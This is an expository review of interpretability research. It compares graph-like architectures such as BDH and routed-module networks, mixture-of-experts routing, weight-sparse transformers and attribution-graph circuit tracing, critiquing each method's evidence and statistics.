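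Kosowski and colleagues give a reason for their cut-off, unlike Salomon, but the model still uses the entries they deleted from the graph. They report that about 5 per cent of neurons are active at a time, which would be about 410 of the 8,192. If activity were unrelated to wiring, the average neuron would receive 0.05 × 5.7 ≈ 0.3 signals through the connections they kept and about 410 through the ones they deleted. The connections they kept are stronger, and connected neurons probably tend to fire together, so the graph may still capture much of what matters. Running the model with only the 46,820 connections and measuring how much worse its predictions get would test this, but Kosowski and colleagues don't report doing so.

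### Modules and hubs in the recovered graph

Kosowski and colleagues measured the block's modularity at many cut-offs and compared it with two null models, a random graph and the product of two random low-rank matrices. The second is a good choice because compression might create apparent modules by itself. It is also close to an untrained BDH-GPU, whose matrices start out random.

Lowering the cut-off from 1.2 to about 1.0 raised the modularity. As the cut-off fell further, the modularity stayed nearly constant until the graph had well over a million edges, while both baselines soon fell to about zero. At a million edges, the average neuron has 128 outgoing connections. A sparse random graph can have high modularity by chance, so this result at high density is better evidence of modules than the modularity of the graph with 46,820 edges. It also means that the finding doesn't depend on one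 particular cut-off. These measurements don't show whether the modules have different functions.

The graph also has hubs. At the 1.2 cut-off, the numbers of incoming and outgoing connections both have heavy tails, meaning that most neurons have few connections and a few have very many. The outgoing numbers are less spread out. Because Kosowski and colleagues draw edges in the direction that signals travel, this suggests that the most extreme hubs receive signals from many neurons, whereas Salomon's hubs are units that many others read. In the drawing, the graph also appears to have a dense core surrounded by a loosely connected periphery.

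Pathway's explainer describes the graph as "scale-free", a term for networks whose connections follow a power law at every scale. In the paper, Kosowski and colleagues more cautiously call the distribution "power-law-like" and treat heavy tails as necessary but not sufficient for scale-free behaviour. Results from the five seeds support the excess of large positive entries, but the detailed figures on modules and hubs cover only one block.

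They also don't compare these figures with a Transformer's, although the same procedure would work. Many of a Transformer's neurons are in its feed-forward blocks. One matrix maps their output into a shared vector, and a matrix in the next layer maps that vector to the next set of neurons. Multiplying the two matrices gives a table of neuron-to-neuron connections much like $D_xE$, if we ignore the attention step between them. Kosowski and colleagues point out this correspondence when they compare what the two architectures can compute. Their smallest Transformer has 1,920 such neurons in each of nine layers, so the tables would be small. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether modules and hubs are specific to BDH or common in trained networks.

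### The currency synapse

The best evidence that individual parts of BDH have identifiable meanings comes from its synapses. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model with 49,152 neurons and eight layers on Parliament transcripts in English paired with Spanish, Portuguese or French. They then reconstructed synapse strengths from recorded neuron activity and searched for synapses whose strengths separated sentences containing a concept from sentences without it.

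Two of the results are called the "currency synapse" and the "country synapse". In the paper's examples, the currency synapse jumps in value after a mention of a currency. It responds to both "British Pound" and its French name, "livre sterling", so it can't just be detecting one string of letters. A synapse may be this selective because it strengthens only when two particular neurons fire in succession, which can pick out a narrower set of occasions than either neuron does alone.

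To test the currency synapse, Kosowski and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. They then ran a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every sentence in one set with every sentence in the other. The statistic U counts the pairs in which the currency sentence has the higher synapse value, with ties counting as half. Out of 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, U was 2,368. The chance that a random currency sentence scores higher than a random politics sentence is therefore

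$$P = \frac{2{,}368}{2{,}500} \approx 0.95$$

If the synapse were uninformative, *P* would be 0.5. The rank-biserial correlation puts the same result on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference between the sets:

$$r = 2P - 1 \approx 0.89$$

Kosowski and colleagues report 0.86, which would correspond to a U of 2,325. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but the effect is large by either figure.

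This is a much better test than anything in Salomon's paper, because the researchers stated a role for one component and checked it on sentences written for the purpose. The apparent selectivity is unlikely to be due to chance, even though there were many synapses to search. The eight layers contain about 19 billion pairs of neurons, but the reported *p*-value is below 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying that by 19 billion still gives a probability of less than one in 5,000 that such a result would appear by chance.

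It is less clear that the synapse is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one concept. The contrast sentences rule out a general response to European politics, but the synapse might still respond to money, trade or prices. A sentence about a bank loan or a budget deficit might raise its value as well. Pathway writes in its explainer that the synapse "reacts to all mentions of currencies" and calls the test "proof of interpretability even at small scales". This is too strong, because some currency sentences scored lower than some politics sentences.

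The test also covers only one synapse. Kosowski and colleagues give examples of the country synapse but no statistics, and they don't report how many concepts they searched for without finding a synapse. If most concepts have one, an interpretability researcher could learn a lot from the model's memory. If they found two synapses after trying a hundred concepts, the memory would be mostly as opaque as any other network's.

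The evidence is also correlational. The synapse's value rises when currencies come up, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to translate them. For each neuron, BDH-GPU's memory compresses 49,152 possible synapses into 256 numbers, and the rest of the calculation depends on those numbers, so the synapse's own value is never stored. To test the synapse's role, one could subtract its contribution from the compressed memory while the model is translating "livre sterling" and see whether the model still writes "pound". Subtracting the contributions of other synapses of similar strength would provide a control.

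Kosowski and colleagues again make no comparison with a Transformer, though they acknowledge evidence of monosemantic neurons for important concepts in Transformers. They could have searched one of their own Transformers for a neuron, or a pair of neurons active in succession, that separated the same 100 sentences. A similar score would make the currency synapse weak evidence for the benefits of a graph.

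The currency synapse also comes from a different model than the recovered graph. Kosowski and colleagues don't report whether the two neurons it connects are hubs, or whether they belong to the same module. The work on BDH therefore doesn't show what roles the neurons in the recovered graph have, or where a connection with a probable role, such as the currency synapse, would fit in that graph.

### Joining two models

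In another experiment, Kosowski and colleagues trained a model with 24,576 neurons to translate between English and Spanish, copied it, and trained one copy on French and the other on Portuguese. They then put the neurons of both copies into one model of 49,152 neurons, averaged the few remaining parameters, and tested the combined model without more training. The table gives the average prediction loss, where lower is better.

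| Translation | Copy trained on that language | Joined model |
|---|---|---|
| French to English | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese to English | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| English to French | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| English to Portuguese | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The joined model translated into English almost as well as the separate copies. When it translated out of English, it mixed French, Portuguese and Spanish, sometimes within one word. Pathway's explainer presents this kind of merging as a benefit of BDH's modularity. The result suggests that large groups of neurons can keep working when others join them. But the French neurons evidently still affected the output when the task was Portuguese, so the two halves were not cleanly separate modules.

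### Activity that falls when the input is predictable

The figure of 5 per cent active neurons is easier to interpret than Salomon's activity figures because BDH-GPU sets negative signals to exactly zero, so nobody has to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active. In a model with 32,768 neurons, 5 per cent is about 1,640 neurons per character. Kosowski and colleagues did not penalise activity during training. They report the figure inconsistently, for *x* in one place and for *y* in others. A neuron's *y* is a multiple of its *x*, so *y* cannot be active in more neurons than *x*.

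They also tested whether activity depends on how predictable the text is by training a four-layer model with 65,536 neurons on an artificial task. Each sequence began with the same 13 letters, followed by a random eight-letter word repeated eight times. In layer 2, between 4.0 and 7.5 per cent of neurons (roughly 2,600 to 4,900) were active while the model was memorising the word. This fell to about 2.5 per cent (1,600) during the repetitions.

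Pathway's explainer describes this as neurons getting "bored". The effect could be used to flag the points in a text where a model encounters something new. But the result comes from one small model trained on a single artificial task, and it concerns how many neurons are active, not what they represent.

### Replications and criticism

Independent work on BDH has so far focused on whether it can be trained. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) reports training a BDH with 25.3 million parameters on 100 million bytes of Polish text. The loss fell from 5.6 to 1.41, and the model wrote grammatically plausible sentences. In the discussion of *The Dragon Hatchling* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, another developer described adapting BDH to classify small images. It reached 79.5 per cent accuracy, against about 74 per cent for a small Transformer. Neither project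 tried to reproduce the recovered graph or the currency synapse.

A reader in the same discussion found BDH's interpretability less impressive because autoencoders already seem to recover concepts from ordinary language models. These autoencoders are second networks trained to split a model's activity into separate features. CodeSOTA similarly calls the paper's tests compelling but notes that they lack a full comparison with autoencoders or with methods that trace a network's internal circuits.

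BDH is only partly interpretable by design. Pathway's *BDH Explainer* claims that the model's interpretability "emerges from the architecture itself rather than from post-hoc explanation", and exact zeros and shared matrices do leave less to analyse. But finding the currency synapse required a search after training. When a reader on Hugging Face asked about the graph-based version, a reply on behalf of the project also advised training BDH-GPU first and then analysing its activity, matrices and memory to see the graph.

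The harshest critic replied anonymously to MTIzNDU2Nzg5 in *BDH (Baby Dragon Hatchling)*, a thread on the forum of the brain-research company Numenta. The critic objected that Pathway had released only the GPU version, and that this was an ordinary recurrent model trained by gradient descent, with no Hebbian learning and no monosemanticity. The critic is right about the training, as Kosowski and colleagues confirm, but overlooks the model's memory, which changes by a Hebbian rule as the model reads, even though the trained weights stay fixed. The critic gave no evidence against monosemanticity. CodeSOTA suggests a replication that would test for it, in which researchers choose the concepts before looking at the model, include negative controls, and repeat the search on models trained from several seeds.

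## Networks that learn routes between larger modules

The graph that Kosowski and colleagues recovered from BDH has too many connections to check one by one. A network with fewer, larger units could avoid this problem. Each unit can be a module with a million or more parameters, and a learned router can send each piece of the input from one module to another. The router's choices form a short record of where each piece went, which people can study without examining the activity inside the modules.

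Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) make this case in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, which introduces a design called DNA. In one of their image models, a small square of the picture has a state of 384 numbers at each of 11 routed steps, or 4,224 numbers in all, while its route is a list of 11 modules.

### Choosing modules step by step

A DNA starts as a pool of modules with no fixed order. In the main experiments, each module is an ordinary Transformer block. The input arrives in pieces, which are word fragments (tokens) for text and squares of 16 by 16 pixels (patches) for images. All pieces first pass through one or two fixed modules, and then the routed steps begin:

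1. A router multiplies the piece's current state by a matrix of learned weights. This gives one score per module, which the router converts into positive weights $\rho_i$ that sum to 1.
2. The piece goes to the module with the highest weight or, in the "top-2" version, to the two highest.
3. Each module processes the pieces it has received. Its attention mechanism compares only these pieces, so two patches in different modules cannot exchange information at that step.
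4. The network combines the results with the old state *h*:

$$h^{\text{new}} = h + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} \rho_i\,\big(M_i(h) - h\big)$$

5. The next router scores the modules again, using the new state.

Suppose three modules, A, B and C, have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a token's state is the single number 2. Module A would turn this into 5, and B into 1. In the top-1 version, the token visits only A, and its new state is 2 + 0.6 × (5 − 2) = 3.8. If the second router picks C and the third picks A, the token's path is [A, C, A]. In the top-2 version, the first step gives 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.5, and the record is a list of pairs, which Cowsik and colleagues call a ribbon.

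Each step has its own router, but module A is the same component wherever it appears in a path. The path leaves out the router's weights, so a token that enters A with a weight of 0.6 has the same path as one that enters with 0.99, although A changes the second token much more.

### Accuracy against ordinary Transformers

Cowsik and colleagues report that their image models are competitive with ViT-Small, a Transformer with 22 million parameters. For text, they trained DNAs and a Transformer the size of GPT-2 Medium on about 21 billion tokens. LAMBADA, in the table below, tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

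| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Validation loss | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 406 million | 406 million | 2.720 | 33.8% |
| DNA, top-1 | 406 million | 583 million | 2.754 | 28.7% |
| DNA, top-2 | 433 million | 603 million | 2.674 | 34.0% |

The top-2 model does slightly better than the Transformer but stores about 50 per cent more parameters. Cowsik and colleagues interpret the language paths of the top-1 model, which does slightly worse than the Transformer. That was a sensible choice because a single path is easier to read than several, but it means that the best evidence on accuracy and the best evidence on interpretability come from different models. All the DNAs also ran more slowly and used more memory than their dense counterparts.

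### Paths for edges, trumpets and full stops

To interpret the image model, Cowsik and colleagues ranked its paths by how many patches followed each one and looked at random patches from four of them. The 5th-ranked path mostly carried edges, and the 15th carried areas of flat colour. Rarer paths were more specific, with the 775th carrying parts of brass instruments and the 941st carrying puzzle pieces. When the researchers coloured the patches of a photograph by path, the object, the background and the boundary between them often had different colours.

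In the language model, one common path carried forms of the verb "to be", and the second most common carried the ends of sentences. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the model uses full stops to gather information about a whole sentence. Many rare paths made less sense. Some carried common words, perhaps because of their context, but the researchers did not confirm this.

They also examined where individual routers sent tokens in two short passages. In both, the first router sent punctuation to module 27 and word pieces to module 29. Module 9 received words about neurons in a passage on neural networks, and "breakfast", "lunch" and "dinner" in a passage about meals. These two groups of words have little in common, so a label for module 9 based on one passage would have failed on the other.

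Cowsik and colleagues reconstructed images from routing decisions. They started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the routers gave as much weight as possible to the modules that the original image had used. Matching only the first three steps produced edges and textures, matching the first six added patches of light and dark, and matching the first seven produced a recognisable object. The model classified a reconstructed hummingbird correctly, but it classified a reconstructed spaniel as a papillon, another breed of dog, and a reconstructed bell pepper as a spotlight.

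This shows that the routes contain a lot of information about the image, which is less surprising given that the network makes 2,156 routing decisions for the 196 patches in each image. People may still be unable to read that information, just as they can't read the raw data of a compressed photograph, even though it contains nearly everything in the original. The paths of edges and puzzle pieces are better evidence that people can read the routes, but Cowsik and colleagues judged them by eye and showed only a handful.

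### Random routers also produce structured paths

With up to 18 modules to choose from at each of 11 steps, a patch could take up to 18¹¹, or about 64 trillion, paths, but a few paths carry a large share of the traffic. Cowsik and colleagues found that path frequencies follow a power law, in which a path's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to a fixed exponent, −1.2 for the trained language model. At first sight, this suggests that training has organised the network into heavily and lightly used paths.

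But Cowsik and colleagues report that path use in untrained models with random weights also follows a power law, with an exponent of −1, for both images and text. We should therefore expect even an untrained DNA to have a few heavily used paths and many rarely used ones, so the power law alone is not evidence of specialisation.

Training may still make the distribution steeper. With an exponent of −1, the hundredth path is a hundredth as common as the first, while with −1.2 it is about 1/250 as common. If a million paths were in use, the top hundred would carry about 36 per cent of tokens with an exponent of −1 and 68 per cent with −1.2. However, this difference depends on one reported exponent, without a range across training runs.

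Cowsik and colleagues found that an untrained DNA also groups similar patches, and that patches on the same route looked nearly identical. They attribute this to how they set the starting weights, which keeps similar inputs similar as they pass through the network. Matching patches on a route are therefore not enough to show that the model has learned a category. The trained model's brass instruments are more persuasive because they vary more in appearance, though measuring this variation would be better than judging it from pictures.

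The same reasoning applies to the language results. Every full stop enters the network as the same vector, so even random routers should tend to send them along the same path. "Is" and "were" start out as unrelated random vectors, so a path that collects forms of "to be" is a better sign of learning.

Busy modules need a similar check. In the early steps of the top-1 image model, the routers pick almost the same modules whatever the input. Nearly all patches pass through these modules, which makes them hubs, but this may only be because every patch needs the same early processing. The language models often send a token through the same module more than once, but two of them did so on different documents. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that this reuse is most likely random.

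### Hubs that the designer asked for

A hub can also come from a preference that the designer builds into training. The clearest example is *Neural Attentive Circuits*, in which Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2022) trained networks with hundreds of modules to learn which modules should communicate. Each module has a "code", which adjusts its calculations, and a "signature", a vector that determines its connections. The probability of an edge between modules *i* and *j* is

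$$P_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/\epsilon}, \qquad d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(s_i, s_j)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the signatures. With ε = 1, the value used in the image experiments, two modules whose signatures point the same way always connect. At right angles the probability is 0.37, and for opposite signatures it is still 0.14. The network draws its edges at random using these probabilities, and the connected modules then exchange messages by attention. Training moves the signatures, and so changes the graph.

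When Rahaman and colleagues let the task alone shape the graph, all the signatures collapsed to the same value and every module connected to every other. To prevent this, they added a penalty for departing from a target graph:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{i \neq j}\big(P_{ij} - P^{\text{target}}_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)^2$$

Here π matches each module to a position in the target to make the two graphs as similar as possible. If the target contains hubs, the penalty pushes the network to form hubs, and training determines only which modules become hubs. The researchers call the target a prior and tried four priors on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. They also tested the networks on art, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

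| Prior | Shape of the target graph | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | A few hubs and many weakly connected modules | 60.76% | 19.52% |
| Planted partition | Separate groups with some links between them | 60.71% | 19.42% |
| Ring of cliques | Tight groups arranged in a ring | 60.54% | 20.03% |
| Erdős–Rényi | Every pair equally likely to connect | 60.33% | 19.83% |

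All four beat Perceiver IO, a similar network without the learned graph, which scored 58.89 and 17.57 per cent. But the choice of prior made little difference. The best and worst scores on photographs differ by 0.43 points, while the sampling error with 10,000 test images is about half a point per score. A network can apparently do this task about equally well whether its prior favours hubs, cliques or neither. Someone who saw only the finished scale-free network might conclude that the task needs a few central coordinators, when the designers had chosen a prior that favours them.

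The Erdős–Rényi prior does not favour hubs, yet after Rahaman and colleagues removed the weakest 97 per cent or more of connections, the remaining graph resembled a scale-free one. So the task may favour some hubs after all. The hubs could also result from the geometry of the signatures, because a module whose signature lies near the average direction will be close to many others. Measuring the same graph with random signatures would help to separate these explanations.

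The well-connected modules seem to matter. Rahaman and colleagues could remove more than 80 per cent of the modules, starting with the least connected, with little loss of accuracy. However, they didn't compare this with removing modules in a random order, so accuracy may have held up partly because many modules were redundant.

They also trained a version to judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. This version draws a new graph for each input and uses no prior. Sentences about counting produced different graphs from sentences about spatial relations, which suggests that the graph can reflect the kind of reasoning required. But the test sentences came from templates, such as "There are exactly" followed by a number and an object, so the graphs may have reflected the wording. All the graphs had much the same overall shape, with two large cliques and a few modules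 bridging them.

ThalNet, an older design, shows that designers can influence both a graph's shape and how readable it is (Hafner, Irpan and colleagues, 2017, *Learning Hierarchical Information Flow with Recurrent Neural Modules*). Its modules write their outputs to a shared centre, and each module learns which parts of the centre to read at the next step. In networks with more than four modules, one module usually came to read from all the others and combine their information. That module acts as a hub that gathers messages, as the most extreme hubs in BDH seem to do.

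Hafner and colleagues saw similar patterns across random seeds, which is more than Salomon reports. But they worked out the connections by hand from pictures of the weights, and acknowledge that a formal measure would help. The pictures were clear only with some reading methods. Plain learned weights were noisy and hard to interpret, so the researchers used a normalised version in which raising one weight pushes the others towards zero. Some of the graph's clarity therefore came from this normalisation.

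### What expert routing follows

Most evidence about learned routes comes from mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the leading language models. These are layered networks in which each layer contains a set of modules called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Designers usually add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, which acts as a prior against hubs. If no expert in such a model receives many more tokens than the rest, the penalty is probably the reason.

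Researchers disagree about whether routers respond to a token's identity, its position or its meaning. The answer seems to depend partly on the layer. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) placed the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in one about coding. The first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used many of the same experts for both, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. Routing thus depends mainly on the token's identity in early layers and more on context in later ones.

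A token's position may also affect routing in early layers. Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, trained a simple classifier on the token states that enter the first expert layer of the model OLMoE. The classifier identified which half of a 256-token passage a token came from 92 per cent of the time, but its exact position only 3.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent by chance. The router could therefore use position, though this result doesn't show that it does.

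*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) tested more directly what routers use. A router multiplies a token's state by a matrix, so it can respond only to the directions in the state that the matrix picks out. In gpt-oss-20b, these make up at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions, and changing the rest cannot affect the choice of expert at that layer. Across six models, the part of the state that routers can use contained little information about language, token identity or position, except in the earliest and last layers. This fits the results on "apple" and on position in OLMoE. But a part with so few dimensions would contain less information about most things, so this comparison alone does not show that routers ignore these features in favour of meaning.

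The paths provide better evidence. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens that used the same sequence of top experts in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words that mean the same thing but share no characters with it. In another model, they traced 500 colons and found that those in type annotations (labels in program code), those introducing lists and those in clock times took visibly different routes. The routes may have differed because the colons had different jobs, or because one set came from computer code. Comparing two uses of the colon within the same program would help show which.

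*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar example, in which "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "bank" in "The central bank" shared only 14 per cent of their experts in the first two routing layers. We can't tell how much of this difference is due to meaning without knowing how much the routes for "bank" differ between two sentences about rivers.

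Wang and colleagues make the strongest case against treating a token's route as a sign of its meaning. They examined which experts three models used when processing solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 competition maths questions. Solutions to the same question by two reasoning models shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different questions by one reasoning model. The routes evidently depended as much on which model wrote the solution as on the problem. They also prove that similar token states must get similar router scores, but dissimilar states can too, so tokens on the same route need not have anything obvious in common.

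Counting paths has problems too. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) found paths that mostly carried punctuation, names or verbs of speech. Their sample of about 7 million tokens could cover only a small fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths in a model with 24 layers of 16 experts, so the low usage they point out was unavoidable. The entropy they report for ordinary routing, 22.2 bits, corresponds to 4.8 million equally common paths, so most of these tokens shared their path with few or no others. Most of this variety may be unimportant, because restricting a version with partly shared routers to 500 paths for most of its training barely changed its average score on eight tests (48.9 per cent, against 48.7 without the restriction).

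Gu and colleagues also trained a model with frozen random routers. Its perplexity was 16.14, compared with 12.91 for learned routing, so learning the routes improved prediction. They didn't report which words shared paths in the random model. Doing so would have provided the same check that Cowsik and colleagues made.

What each expert specializes in also depends on the unit the designer chooses to route. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which routing each token separately produced experts for shallow syntactic features, while routing whole passages produced experts for topics. But designing a router to be readable may not help much. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) tested one such router and found that the tokens each expert received were about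 as closely related as with other kinds of routing.

Researchers may have to study a network's activity to explain its routes well, even though routes were supposed to make that unnecessary. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used an autoencoder to split the activity of gpt-oss-20b into features, then described each expert by the features that best predicted its use. They scored the descriptions by how well another language model could use them to predict when the expert would be active. Descriptions based on features scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for those based on the tokens each expert received.

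## The view that layered networks can be read as graphs too

Lasy and colleagues needed an autoencoder to explain routing, and autoencoders work just as well on networks without routers. This suggests an alternative to the view of Salomon and Pathway. On this alternative view, an ordinary layered network already contains a communication graph, with neurons as its units and weights as its connections. The graph is hard to read because nearly every possible connection exists and many of them matter a little. If that is the real obstacle, a network becomes readable once only a few connections matter, and it matters little whether its units sit in layers or exchange messages in rounds.

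### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. In a dense model, each neuron reads from and writes to every position, or channel, in the list. Most of the paper's models had 2,048 channels, but in the sparsest ones only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron used only a few channels.

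Training begins with a dense network. After each step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training until it reaches the target. Zeroed weights still receive updates at every step, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough to be kept.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the nodes and connections that the model needs for that task. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight. The search has three steps:

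1. Give every node an on/off switch. Switching a node off holds it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the input.
2. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes left on}$$

3. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a fixed task loss, usually 0.15. This corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

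The circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Part of this difference may be automatic, because the main measure of size is the number of edges, and any given set of nodes has fewer edges between them when most weights are zero. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories and counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

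The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit let Gao and colleagues correctly predict an error in the complete model. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The team reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the complete model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Interpreting each of three circuits took about a researcher-day, though the team had chosen tasks that seemed simple. They also doubt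 that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without data from the task, since its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablating nodes, which meant holding each one at its average. The model could still do the task when they ablated every node outside a circuit, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit's nodes. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary in this sense, though a circuit could pass both tests and still work differently on its own than it does inside the full model.

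Drori found several cases of this. In one, Drori searched for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95 per cent accuracy, while the sensible version needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was active on male names in the original model but on female names once the rest of the network was switched off.

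The most worrying case involved sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only pairs of opposite gender. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first person's gender or the one opposite to the second person's. Only the first method works on pairs of the same gender. On those pairs, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the circuits gave it almost none, so relying on one of them would have led to badly wrong predictions about the model.

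One possible explanation, from a commenter on Drori's post, is that with enough nodes to choose from, a search can switch off important nodes whose effects happen to cancel, and so reach almost any result with a small circuit. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero rather than to their average values, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. As Drori points out, the problem is in the search, so it doesn't show that training with sparse weights is a mistake.

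Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. To pass, restoring the weight only in the places the program described had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25 per cent. The program also had to keep working on new text.

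| Model | Type | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model, same architecture | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where the sparse one does about six times better. But at least 85 per cent of the remaining connections in the sparse models have no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. The test may understate how interpretable dense models are, because a group of weights could have a clear function even if no single weight does.

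### The price of sparsity, and ways around it

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered zeros break up. On Nvidia's H100, the units for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Sparser weights also make a model of fixed total size worse at prediction. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones.

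Making an existing model sparse after training takes less compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix *W* as a product *AB* of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a small unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. BDH-GPU does roughly the reverse, since its compact matrices multiply out to a huge graph. For the same accuracy, the method used less than 1 per cent of the data that competing methods needed, and its circuits had fewer active edges. It worked on a 27-billion-parameter model, but Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix there. They replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices only in the smallest GPT-2, and had to fine-tune the result.

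Sparse activity can make a network easier to interpret even when its weights are dense. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer transformer in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at a time. A language model described each neuron and then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a dense transformer with the same loss and 50 per cent for chance. This is good support for the rival view, because the network has ordinary layers and nobody trained it to form a graph.

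### Extracting a graph from a finished model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that leaves the original model unchanged and builds a more readable substitute for part of it. The method produces an attribution graph for one prompt at a time.

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks. The transcoder has many more units, called features, than the blocks have neurons, but very few are active at once, which encourages each to respond to one recognisable thing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token.

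The researchers then run the model on a prompt and freeze its attention weights at the values they take. They also add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these in place, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active *s* is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the path between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature with activity 2 connects to a "say Austin" feature with strength 0.5, and a "capital" feature with activity 3 connects to it with strength 0.2. If an error node contributes −0.1, the "say Austin" feature receives 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. We can say exactly how much each source contributed, though not what the error node represents.

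A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the explanation. Finally, people group features with similar meanings by hand.

The method's best-known example comes from the companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model evidently used the intermediate "Texas" step, although the graph also includes a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

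### How much the extracted graph misses

The two papers report what the method leaves out more openly than most papers do. The first four figures below come from a small 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts where the substitute's top prediction matches the model's | about 50% |
| Error in reproducing the feed-forward outputs | 11.5% |
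| Influence from prompt to output that avoids error nodes, in a representative graph | 61% |
| Input to important nodes that comes from features or the prompt, in the same graph | 80% |
| Prompts where the graph gave satisfying insight, Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |

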